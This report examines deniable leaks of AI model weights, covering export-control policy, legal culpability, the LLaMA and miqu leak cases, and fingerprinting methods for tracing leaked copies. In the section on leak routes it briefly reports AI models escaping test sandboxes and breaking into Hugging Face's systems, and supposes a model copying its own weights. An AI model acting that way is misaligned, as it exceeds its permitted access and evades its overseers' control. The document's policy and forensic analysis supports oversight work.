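# Deniable leaks of AI model weights and the enforcement of limits on open release

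## Why a leak can defeat a ban on releasing model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and make up the model. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model, alter it and pass it on. The developers of most leading models keep that file on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers. Other developers deliberately publish the file for anyone to download, which is called open release. Some writers and officials want to limit open release of the most powerful models, because a developer who publishes the file permanently loses control of it.

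A leak is any public appearance of weights that the developer says it did not authorise, whatever the cause. A ban on open release does not obviously cover leaks. A developer or state that wanted the weights to be public could therefore cause a leak, or knowingly allow one, and deny having chosen to do so. A leak is deniable if nobody can prove that choice.

### Why nobody can take back a published copy

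The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes access to models as a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, customers can use it through an app, send it requests from their own software, or fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) while the weights stay with the developer. Outsiders can download the weights only at the far end, sometimes with the training code and data. Most published models come without that code and data, which is why specialists call them "open-weight" rather than "open source". The difference matters little for a ban, since the weights are enough to run the model.

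Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, which stops many casual users but not people who have already saved the file or posted it elsewhere. The developer of a published model also cannot make anyone install a fix, whereas the developer of a closed model can fix a fault for every user at once. Anyone with the weights can remove safeguards by training the model not to refuse requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counts more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual word for a copy with its refusals removed.

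A leaked model may well be worse than a published one. Before a planned release, the developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, bring in auditors, or widen access in stages. OpenAI fine-tuned its own gpt-oss models for harmful use before publishing them in August 2025, and reported that they stayed below its high capability thresholds. A leak can release a model without any of these precautions, and closed models are on average more capable than open ones.

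### Whether any country forbids open release

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has a general ban on publishing the weights of a powerful model, and no known treaty contains one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. This does not rule out a ban in some country's national law. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

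China has come closest. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), exporters would need a licence for the weights of any model that meets one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
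- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Under China's draft AI export controls, restricted technology that a developer wants to open-source may qualify for automatic licensing, which would let the export go ahead after registration, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The draft's prohibited classes, which include models trained on what China designates "core data", do not appear to qualify, so for them the proposal would come close to a ban on publishing.

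The catalogue was still a proposal on 3 December 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*. Only a temporary duty to register exports is in force. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed their open releases, according to a state broadcaster's October account relayed in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Even so, some firms have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

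According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary, the Chinese draft exempts AI technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers "or other means". It is unclear whether an unauthorised posting counts as one of those other means. If it does, leaked weights would no longer be subject to the export control.

The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls on AI models. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a control on model weights, which *The Open Weight Paradox* identifies as item 4E091 of the export-control list. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Between those dates, the department showed that it can act without a published rule. On 12 June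 2026, an unpublished letter required Anthropic to obtain export licences before giving any foreign person access to two new closed models, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. The voluntary federal review of new frontier models reportedly exempts open-weight models made by American companies (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, August 2026).

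Most of the American debate over such bans is about Chinese models. The White House prefers banning particular models to a general ban, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its export blacklist.

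The main statement against limits is a letter of July 2026, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It had 25 signatories at first, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, and later more than 70. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that prohibition would push innovation abroad and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Many signatories have a business interest in open models, as The Decoder points out. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Yet the company also opposes a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Brookings' *Why Open Weight Models Are Crucial for American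 AI Leadership* argues that banning Chinese models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, by contrast, argues that the government should outlaw open models that fail a safety assessment.

### What the enforcer would have to prove

Suppose a country's law said only that no developer may publish the weights of a model above some threshold. The enforcer, whether a regulator, a court or a treaty body, would have to show that a file holds the weights of a covered model, that the file became public, and that the developer published it. The last is easy to prove in an open release, because the developer announces the model, posts it under its own name and attaches a licence.

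After a leak the same file turns up under a name that nobody recognises, and the developer says that someone took it. The bytes can be identical in both cases, and they hold no trace of what anyone in the company intended. Evidence of a decision, if there was one, lies in messages, access records and people's memories, and most of that is in the hands of the party under suspicion. A ban that punishes only the decision to publish will then fail for want of proof, although the public has the weights just as it would after a release. (Duties to keep weights secure, which some current laws impose, turn on precautions instead of decisions.)

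A leak does not give the developer everything that a release would. Tech Policy Press argues that an American ban could reach Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, and that a banned model is harder to find and run without them. Careful businesses would also hesitate to use a leaked model. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash told congressional investigators it checks model files against cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. A leaked file comes with no hash from a publisher who stands behind it. So a leak defeats a ban more completely when the aim was to keep the weights from people determined to misuse them than when it was to keep the model out of ordinary commerce.

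### How weights get out, and the ladder of mental states

Criminal law commonly grades an act by the state of mind behind it. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, defines four grades, and strict liability adds a rung at the bottom for cases where fault does not matter. Applied to a leak, they run as follows:

- Purpose: the person wants the weights to become public.
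- Knowledge: the person is practically certain that they will.
- Recklessness: the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it.
- Negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk but ought to have seen it. The Code requires a gross departure from reasonable care, while a civil court usually asks only whether the holder took the care that a reasonable holder would have taken.
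- No fault: the person took reasonable care and the weights got out anyway. Only strict liability reaches this case.

Weights can reach the public by five routes. The table places the developer, meaning the people who run it, on the ladder for each.

| Route | Who puts the file out | Where the developer stands |
|---|---|---|
| Approved release | The developer, openly | Purpose |
| Leak that the leadership wants or tolerates | Someone whom the leadership directs, helps or declines to stop | Purpose or knowledge |
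| Insider or recipient acting alone | An employee, or a researcher, customer or contractor with a copy | Recklessness, negligence or no fault |
| Theft by an outsider | A criminal group, a rival or a foreign state | Recklessness, negligence or no fault |
| Copying by the model itself | No person | Recklessness, negligence or no fault |

The person who uploads the file and the company that held it often have different levels of culpability. An engineer who posts the weights in defiance of the employer acts with purpose, while the employer's only fault may be trusting the wrong person. If the developer is a large company, one manager may have known something the board did not, and a court then has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's.

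"Tolerates" is the hard word in the table, because the same leak can follow from four different states of mind in a manager. A manager who hears that an engineer will post the file that night, and does nothing, allows the leak knowingly. One who strongly suspects it and takes care not to find out is wilfully blind, and the Code treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes the opposite. A manager who knows only that dozens of contractors have unrecorded access, and keeps putting off the repair, is reckless. Recklessness falls short of a deniable leak because nobody wanted or knowingly allowed the outcome. A manager who never thought about access at all may be negligent.

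A developer that takes reasonable care may still have its model weights stolen. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers, although as of December 2025 they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights.

Copying by the model itself is the most speculative route to a leak, but the steps before it have already happened. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how OpenAI models under test in July 2026 got out of their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither account mentions a model copying its own weights. If a model did so, there would be no human uploader to judge, and the legal question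 would be what the developer's staff knew about the risk and what they did about it.

### Who might want a deniable leak

A firm that trails its rivals has the clearest commercial reason to leak its model's weights. Free weights draw customers away from expensive closed models. The congressional report that Uren discusses found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (the unit of text by which providers charge) as Chinese ones. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June 2026, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. A ban would stop the trailing firm from competing by releasing free weights, but a leak would still let it do so in part. However, the firm would give up a model that may have cost hundreds of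 millions of dollars, and it could not openly take credit or sell support.

A state under sanctions might want model weights to become public for strategic reasons. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, read China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its shortage of computing power that also gives domestic chipmakers a model to optimise for. A government that valued those effects but had signed a treaty against open release would have a reason to allow a leak. China has no such reason at present for most of its models, because it can let developers publish them openly. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to confine its most sensitive models to domestic use, which would give it a reason to prevent leaks of those models.

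Staff may favour openness on principle, and they can cite the events of July in support. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work, so the company ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware instead. An employee who concluded from this that a ban harms defenders might publish the weights without permission. That would be a deniable leak only if someone in charge learned of the plan and let it proceed; otherwise, it would be an insider acting alone.

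Deniable leaks are a possibility for investigators to test. No known leak has turned out to be one, including the two best-known cases, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and the Mistral model that appeared as "miqu" in 2024. The evidence on motive is also indirect. It concerns why firms and governments favour open release where the law allows it, and nobody has documented a firm or a government choosing a leak instead. Even a clear motive wouldn't show that a leak was deliberate. A firm that is behind its rivals may have a reason to leak its weights, but it may also have less to spend on security, which would make a real theft more likely.

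## The LLaMA and miqu leaks

LLaMA and miqu both leaked after their developers had given copies to selected outsiders. Meta sent LLaMA to approved researchers in early 2023. Mistral, a French AI company, gave early customers the model that became known as miqu, which appeared publicly in January 2024. Neither company has published evidence of who posted its files. Meta never said whom it suspected, and Mistral blamed a customer's employee without naming the person or the customer. At the time, there was no general ban on open release for either company to evade.

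### How Meta shared LLaMA

Meta's staff disagreed about whether to publish the model. According to The New York Times (2023), researchers in Paris had built it under the name Genesis and wanted to release it openly, but the company's legal and policy teams resisted. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Mark Zuckerberg that an open approach could attract regulators who were already scrutinizing Meta. The newspaper cited five unnamed sources for the resistance and two for Newstead's warning. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, supported open release and had long argued that outside developers would improve an open model much faster than Meta could alone.

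Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and published the code for running it, but people had to apply for the weights. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes the terms, under which Meta would approve academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society "on a case-by-case basis". The licence ruled out commercial use. Goldman (2024) recounts in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that LeCun publicly attributed this caution to the reception of Galactica, a model for scientific text that Meta had withdrawn in November 2022 after three days of criticism.

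Approved applicants could download the complete weights and keep them, so Meta depended on each recipient's good faith and security. The New York Times reports that 4,000 outside researchers had access and that Meta received more than 100,000 requests. It is unclear how many of the 4,000 had their copies when the leak happened a week after the announcement, so the figure is best read as the maximum number of authorised outside recipients who could have been the source. Meta's own staff also had access, and so did anyone who had borrowed or stolen a recipient's copy.

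### The torrent of 3 March 2023

Someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday 3 March, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no single server that a company could have shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also dates the leak to Friday.

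Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* names the poster as "llamanon" and puts the post at about 9.45 on Thursday evening in India, which was Thursday morning in the United States. Time zones therefore don't explain why the American outlets dated the post to Friday. Perhaps the first post went up on Thursday and most people noticed it a day later. The discrepancy would matter to anyone comparing the post with Meta's download records, because a day's difference could add or rule out many recipients as possible sources.

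Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, saying this would "save bandwidth". The proposal also linked to Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine read as a dig at the approval process.

The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, an experienced machine-learning engineer, compared them with the official version that Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched. Several other researchers who had downloaded the torrent also considered it legitimate. But the comparison doesn't show whose copy the leaker used.

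Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about whether the files were authentic or where they came from. It gave several outlets a statement that defended its release strategy and said "some have tried to circumvent the approval process." That phrase could describe someone who gained access with a false application, a recipient who passed on a copy, or members of the public who downloaded the torrent. Vice noted that Meta did not deny the leak, but Meta also did not say how it had happened. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, reported within days that the company would continue its open research practices.

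### The download link in the torrent

Analytics India Magazine also claimed, without giving a source, that the leaker had made a serious mistake by leaving in the model a "unique identifier code" that Meta had put there to catch leakers. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), gives a more detailed account in the transcript he published of an interview he gave The Verge on 6 March.

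Presser said that he had started to download the torrent, found that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained a working link to Meta's servers. He thought Meta had sent the link to the leaker, who had then included it by accident. Presser used it to download LLaMA at 220 megabytes a second and told his followers how to do the same. He said that Meta shut the link off within two hours.

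He guessed that Meta had generated a separate link for each approved person, in which case it could find the leaker by going through its list. He also doubted that the leaker worked for Meta, but he had no inside knowledge of either point. His account is still useful, since he described files he had handled himself, and one would expect a sudden shutdown if the link was live. But he was also helping to spread the model and called the leak very fortunate for the world.

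Both reports may refer to a personal download link in a file that accompanied the weights. Di Ferrante's comparison is evidence against an identifier inside the weights themselves. If his official copy and the leaked copy were identical throughout, the weights carried no mark that varied between recipients. Meta has not publicly confirmed either version, so the claim that it could identify the leaker remains unverified. Even a confirmed link would show only whose access the leaker had used, because a recipient can share a link or have it stolen.

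### Takedown requests without a named leaker

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove pages that hosted LLaMA's weights, and Hugging Face complied. Vice reproduces a notice posted by Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, in which Meta described an upload as "an unauthorized distribution" of its property. (Vice attributes the notice to GitHub, probably by mistake.) Delangue also warned users against uploading the weights.

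Meta sent the next known request to GitHub two weeks later. *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, targeted Presser's repository llama-dl. After Meta shut off the download link, Presser had spent 90 minutes copying LLaMA to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, then changed his script to fetch the model from there. The repository held the script but not the weights. GitHub acted within a day. Because Meta alleged that most copies of the repository in other users' accounts also infringed, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

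The notice asked GitHub to confirm that it had taken "appropriate actions" against the account holder, a man who had redistributed the model under a known handle after someone else had leaked it. This is the closest Meta has come, on the public record, to pursuing an individual. Meta has not publicly named, sued or reported the original leaker. It may have acted in private, for instance by cutting off a recipient or complaining to an employer, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

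Meta's notices relied on copyright. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since an automatic process sets the numbers rather than a person. Hosting sites usually remove a file without waiting for a court to decide, so the notices worked against GitHub and Hugging Face, but the torrent stayed available.

It is hard to say how much harm the leak did. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted a wave of personalised spam and phishing. Responding to such warnings in general, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote in a blog post quoted by The Verge that they knew of no documented cases of malicious use. LLaMA was also awkward to use because Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation and the largest version needed hardware that few people owned. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", still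 fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it. In November 2024 Goldman cited a Reuters report that China's army had built military applications on an early version of Llama. It is unclear whether the developers used a leaked copy.

### The senators' letter of 6 June 2023

Three months after the leak, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks in their first sentence. They wrote that the model had appeared on BitTorrent "regrettably, but predictably", and that Meta had distributed it in an "unrestrained and permissive manner". They also pointed out that Meta called the event a leak while its chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success.

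That comes close to accusing Meta of wanting the outcome, but the senators never made that accusation outright. They charged that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", which is the language of negligence. They went further on misuse, writing that the company "must have anticipated the potential for abuse".

The senators had little evidence on the most important point, how strictly Meta had vetted the people who received the model. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes their letter, which says that the model appeared online within days and that Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". The speed of the leak supports this to some extent, but one dishonest recipient could have leaked the model even if Meta had vetted the others well. The senators could not know how strict the vetting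 was, and they asked Meta about it in the letter.

It set out nine numbered questions, the first two with sub-questions, and requested answers by 15 June. The ones that bear on responsibility for the leak asked:

- whether Meta had assessed, before it shared the model, how likely the weights were to reach people without permission, and what would follow;
- how many researchers it had approved, and by what criteria;
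- which technical and administrative safeguards it had used, and which others it had considered;
- who inside and outside the company had been consulted about the risk, and how Meta had reached its decision;
- what it had done since to limit the damage, with copies of any takedown notices;
- whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own systems instead of sending them the weights.

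The other questions covered safeguards against misuse, Meta's policies for future releases and its use of customers' personal data. None of the nine was about who had posted the torrent or whether Meta had identified that person. The senators were examining Meta's care and judgement, and did not need to identify the leaker to do so. Still, a complete answer would have given an investigator the records to start from.

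Meta does not appear to have published a reply. When VentureBeat covered the reaction to the letter, Zuckerberg declined to comment, but he restated Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research" at a staff meeting that week. The letter was a request without legal force, and no known penalty followed.

Several people in the AI industry and academia criticised the senators, mainly for exaggerating the danger. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was helping to reproduce LLaMA's training data, called the letter "misguided" and said spammers had cheaper tools. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, noted that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models and did not regard its release as an unacceptable risk. Manning was defending Meta but, much like the senators, he treated the leak as a release. He spoke of the "open-source release"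 of models like LLaMA, although Meta had openly released only the code.

### What Meta gained

LeCun told Goldman that demand for the leaked model had surprised him and other Meta leaders. Developers and researchers wrote to him, Zuckerberg and chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth, urging the company to publish the model openly. Those messages led to weekly calls about whether the next version should be open. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, were in favour. Other executives asked how Meta would ever charge for something it had given away, and who would be responsible if someone used the model for hacking.

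Zuckerberg chose open release. In June, Meta was reportedly already working on a commercial version despite the senators' inquiries, according to VentureBeat. On 18 July 2023, less than five weeks after the senators' deadline, Meta made Llama 2 available free for "research and commercial use" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*). Anyone could now get the weights without Meta's case-by-case approval, although the licence restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

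By November 2024 people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times, according to Goldman. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, credited the open releases with helping Meta catch up quickly with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But most of that success came from models Meta released deliberately. The leaked LLaMA carried a non-commercial licence, which kept law-abiding businesses from building products on it. The leak showed how many people wanted such a model, and gave advocates of openness inside Meta an argument they had lacked in January.

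The leak also drew official attention, as Newstead had warned an open approach would. The senators' letter came even though Meta had not openly released the weights. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later said that the attempt to restrict access "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". His remark suggests that executives came to regard the controls as leaky, but he made it more than a year after the event, and it does not show what anyone believed in February 2023. LeCun's account has the same weakness, and he had wanted open release all along. Neither account suggests that Meta planned the leak.

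### miqu and the "over-enthusiastic employee"

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted files labelled miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, according to VentureBeat. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, linked to them on 4chan the same day. The label didn't include a developer's name, but "70b" indicated a model with about 70 billion weights.

The files were quantised. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, and quantising replaces it with a shorter, less precise one. Seventy billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 35 at 4 bits. The 4-bit model can run on a well-equipped home computer, with some loss of quality. People soon converted miqu back into the 16-bit format, but this does not recover the original weights, because the precision lost in rounding cannot be restored. The public therefore had a usable model that was somewhat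 worse than the one its developer held.

Users found several hints of the model's origin. Its Hugging Face page gave the same prompt format (the required layout for a user's message) as Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". The model also performed too well to be an ordinary hobbyist's work. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests, and beat Mistral Medium in some. On one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher. These hints were suggestive but weak, because anyone can adopt a prompt format or choose a name, and a good score doesn't show who trained a model.

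Some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model. The company had released Mixtral through a bare torrent link and was known for releasing models with little publicity, so an unexplained upload seemed consistent with its usual practice. Others suspected a rogue employee or customer.

A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, replied on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. To start work quickly with a few selected customers, he said, Mistral had made that model by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had openly released six months earlier.

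Mensch's statement settled whose model it was, since a chief executive has little reason to claim a leaked model that his company did not train. It is weaker evidence of who leaked it. He named neither the employee nor the customer and published nothing that outsiders could check. He also had an interest in being believed, because his account cleared Mistral's own staff. The word "watermarked" suggests that the copy carried an identifying mark, but he did not say that the mark had led Mistral to the source. He added that the company had distributed the model "quite openly", so more people may have had access than "a few selected customers" implies.

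Mistral's response was also much gentler than Meta's. On the Hugging Face page, Mensch proposed an edit suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". Many users thanked him and asked for the original 16-bit weights, while one objected that the model was stolen and that nobody was entitled to it. The files were still up when VentureBeat published its article, and The Decoder saw no sign that the company planned to have them removed. Neither the employee nor the customer was publicly penalized, although Mistral may have ended a contract or made a complaint privately.

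The company lost an old model but gained much favourable publicity. In the same statement, Mensch said that Mistral had made "good progress since" and told readers to "stay tuned", which VentureBeat took as a hint that a rival to GPT-4 was on the way. This is equally consistent with the suspicion that Mistral leaked the model for attention and with a chief executive making the best of a leak he could not reverse. Mistral could also have published the model openly, as it had done with Mixtral, so it had no obvious need to pretend that someone else had released it.

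### NovelAI, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Llama 3.1

NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and images, said in October 2022 that it had discovered unauthorised access to its GitHub account and other repositories on the 6th of that month. Files from the break-in spread by torrent, and hobbyists were soon running what appeared to be the company's image models on their own computers. NovelAI sold access to those models, so it had a clear reason to keep them private. The case seems to conflict with Bengio and colleagues' statement that they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. The discrepancy may depend on what counts as confirmed, because NovelAI reported the theft of software and source code but did not mention weights.

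Two weeks later, on 20 October 2022, the start-up Runway published version 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face under its own name. Stable Diffusion grew out of work by researchers at Runway and LMU Munich, and Stability AI, a London company, had provided computing power. Stability AI called the release a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to take it down. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for the computing power. Stability AI soon withdrew the request. Runway had posted the weights openly and deliberately, so the dispute was over who had the right to authorise the release. A rule against unauthorised release would have to specify who holds that right for any model with more than one developer.

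The early appearance of Llama 3.1 405B had less effect on public access. In July 2024, a torrent of files said to be this model, the largest in Meta's new series, circulated about a day before the official release on 23 July. Nobody has publicly identified the source. Meta was about to publish the weights anyway, so it lost little beyond control of the timing. The leak would have been far more serious if Meta had still been deciding whether the model was safe to release, because it would have made that decision pointless.

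No comparable leak of a major developer's weights in 2025 or 2026 is publicly known. This may be because the most capable closed models now stay on their developers' servers, whereas LLaMA and miqu had been sent to outside recipients. Weights could still have been stolen without the public knowing, since a spy or competitor would have good reason to keep them private.

### What is known, claimed and unknown

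| Case | Known | Claimed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | The leaked files matched Meta's official version. Meta had copies removed from Hugging Face and a download script removed from GitHub, and later released Llama 2 openly. | Presser said that the torrent held the leaker's own download link. The senators said that Meta should have foreseen the spread. | Who posted the torrent, whether Meta identified that person, and how it answered the senators |
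| miqu, January 2024 | Mistral trained the model from Llama 2 and gave it to early customers. Mensch confirmed the leak and asked for attribution. | Mensch blamed a customer's employee. Some users suspected Mistral itself. | The names of the employee and the customer, whether the watermark revealed them, and any private penalty |
| NovelAI, October 2022 | The company reported a break-in and the loss of software and source code. | Users said that the torrent held NovelAI's image models. | Who broke in |
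| Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022 | Runway published the weights under its own name. Stability AI requested a takedown and then withdrew it. | Stability AI called the posting a leak. Runway denied any breach. | What the companies had agreed about release |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Meta officially released the model on 23 July. | Posters said that a torrent from the day before held the same model. | Who posted the torrent and how they got the files |

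## Identifying the weights and tracing the copy

An enforcer with a leaked file needs to know whose model it is and, if the developer gave out several copies, which one was leaked. Mistral acknowledged that miqu was its model, but a developer that faces a penalty has less reason to do so, and the enforcer may have to work from the file alone. Researchers have good tests for identifying a model, but methods for tracing an individual copy are less well tested, and a successful trace is weaker evidence than it seems.

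### Comparing files directly

The simplest check is to compare a hash of the leaked file with a hash of the developer's own copy. If the hashes match, the files are identical. A mismatch does not rule out a copy, since any alteration to the file changes the hash. The quantised miqu files would have failed this check even against Mistral's original. An investigator who has the original and can work out the quantisation method may be able to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

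The check also needs a reference file, or at least a hash, from before the leak. Usually only the developer has one, and a developer under suspicion could hand over the wrong file.

### Natural fingerprints

Training leaves patterns in the weights that survive considerable alteration afterward. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned one of these patterns into a statistical test. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units, whose weights start out random. If two developers train their models separately, unit 40 in one has no special resemblance to unit 40 in the other. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so unit 40 of a fine-tuned copy still looks more like unit 40 of the original than like any other unit.

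The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and measures how well the pairs keep their original order. If the models are unrelated, every order is equally likely, so researchers can calculate exactly how often chance alone would give such a strong result.

In a trial on 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 2, the test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

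Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that miqu derives from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. This supports part of Mensch's account, but it doesn't show that miqu came from Mistral, because anyone could have fine-tuned Llama 2. To test that link, an investigator would need to compare miqu with Mistral's own file. Even then, a positive result would show only that the two models are related, not which came first or whether both descend from a third.

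The exact calculation assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the file. The researchers built another version of the test for cases where someone has. It gave values close to zero for every related pair they tried, including some in which they had retrained entire layers from scratch. It also behaved as a valid test should on 141 unrelated pairs, but there is no mathematical guarantee that it will do so on others, so a court would have weaker evidence in the cases where concealment is most likely.

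Other natural fingerprints vary in how well they last. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two measures based on weights dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models, while the paper's own measure stayed close to its maximum of 1. An enforcer would be safer using several tests, especially since researchers tend to find that their own method works best.

When someone runs a suspect model as a service, an investigator may only be able to send it questions. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests for this that rely on the developer's record of its training data. Since developers may not want to reveal that record, the paper suggests disclosing only part of it, such as the order in which the developer's model was trained on Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider can check the result. The tests require either a large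 amount of text from the suspect model or retraining several other models.

### Inserted fingerprints

A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. This method too works without access to the weights file.

A single matching answer could be a coincidence, so a developer will want to plant many. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) inserted 24,576 pairs of prompts and answers into Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, without a significant loss of quality. They used ordinary English for the prompts and plausible but uncommon continuations for the answers. In one prompt, proteins "play a vital role", and the planted answer continues "as enzymes in the body". Earlier methods either used prompts that were easy to spot and block or could plant only a few hundred pairs.

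A large stock of fingerprints also helps because whoever runs a suspect service can see each test prompt and block it afterwards. The researchers assume that each fingerprint can be used only once. An investigator who has the leaked file can avoid this problem by running the model privately.

Nasery and colleagues then altered their marked model to see how many fingerprints survived. They fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, and merged it with unmarked versions of the same model by averaging the weights in different proportions. The table gives the results for a model with 1,024 fingerprints.

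| Change to the marked model | Fingerprints that still worked |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | 77% |
| Merge in which it made up 80% | 90–96% |
| Merge in equal parts | 61–74% |
| Merge in which it made up 20% | 4–12% |

When the researchers planted 8,192 fingerprints instead, over 60% survived fine-tuning. Leaving out the training steps that protect the model's quality raised the survival rate for 1,024 fingerprints from 77% to 97.1%, but lowered the model's average benchmark score from 61.1 to 58.0.

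The number of planted answers that must survive to identify a copy depends on how often an unmarked model would give them by chance. The researchers chose each answer at random from three candidates, so their proof allows for chance matches on up to a third of the prompts, or about 341 out of 1,024. The roughly 790 that survive fine-tuning are far above that limit. The 40 to 120 that survive the most diluted merge are below it, so the proof no longer rules out a false match. In practice, most of the unmarked models tested gave the planted answers a probability much lower than one in ten, so 120 matches would still be suspicious, though 40 might not be. Heavy dilution may also be rare after a leak, because it requires a closely related unmarked model, which the developer of a closed model may never have published.

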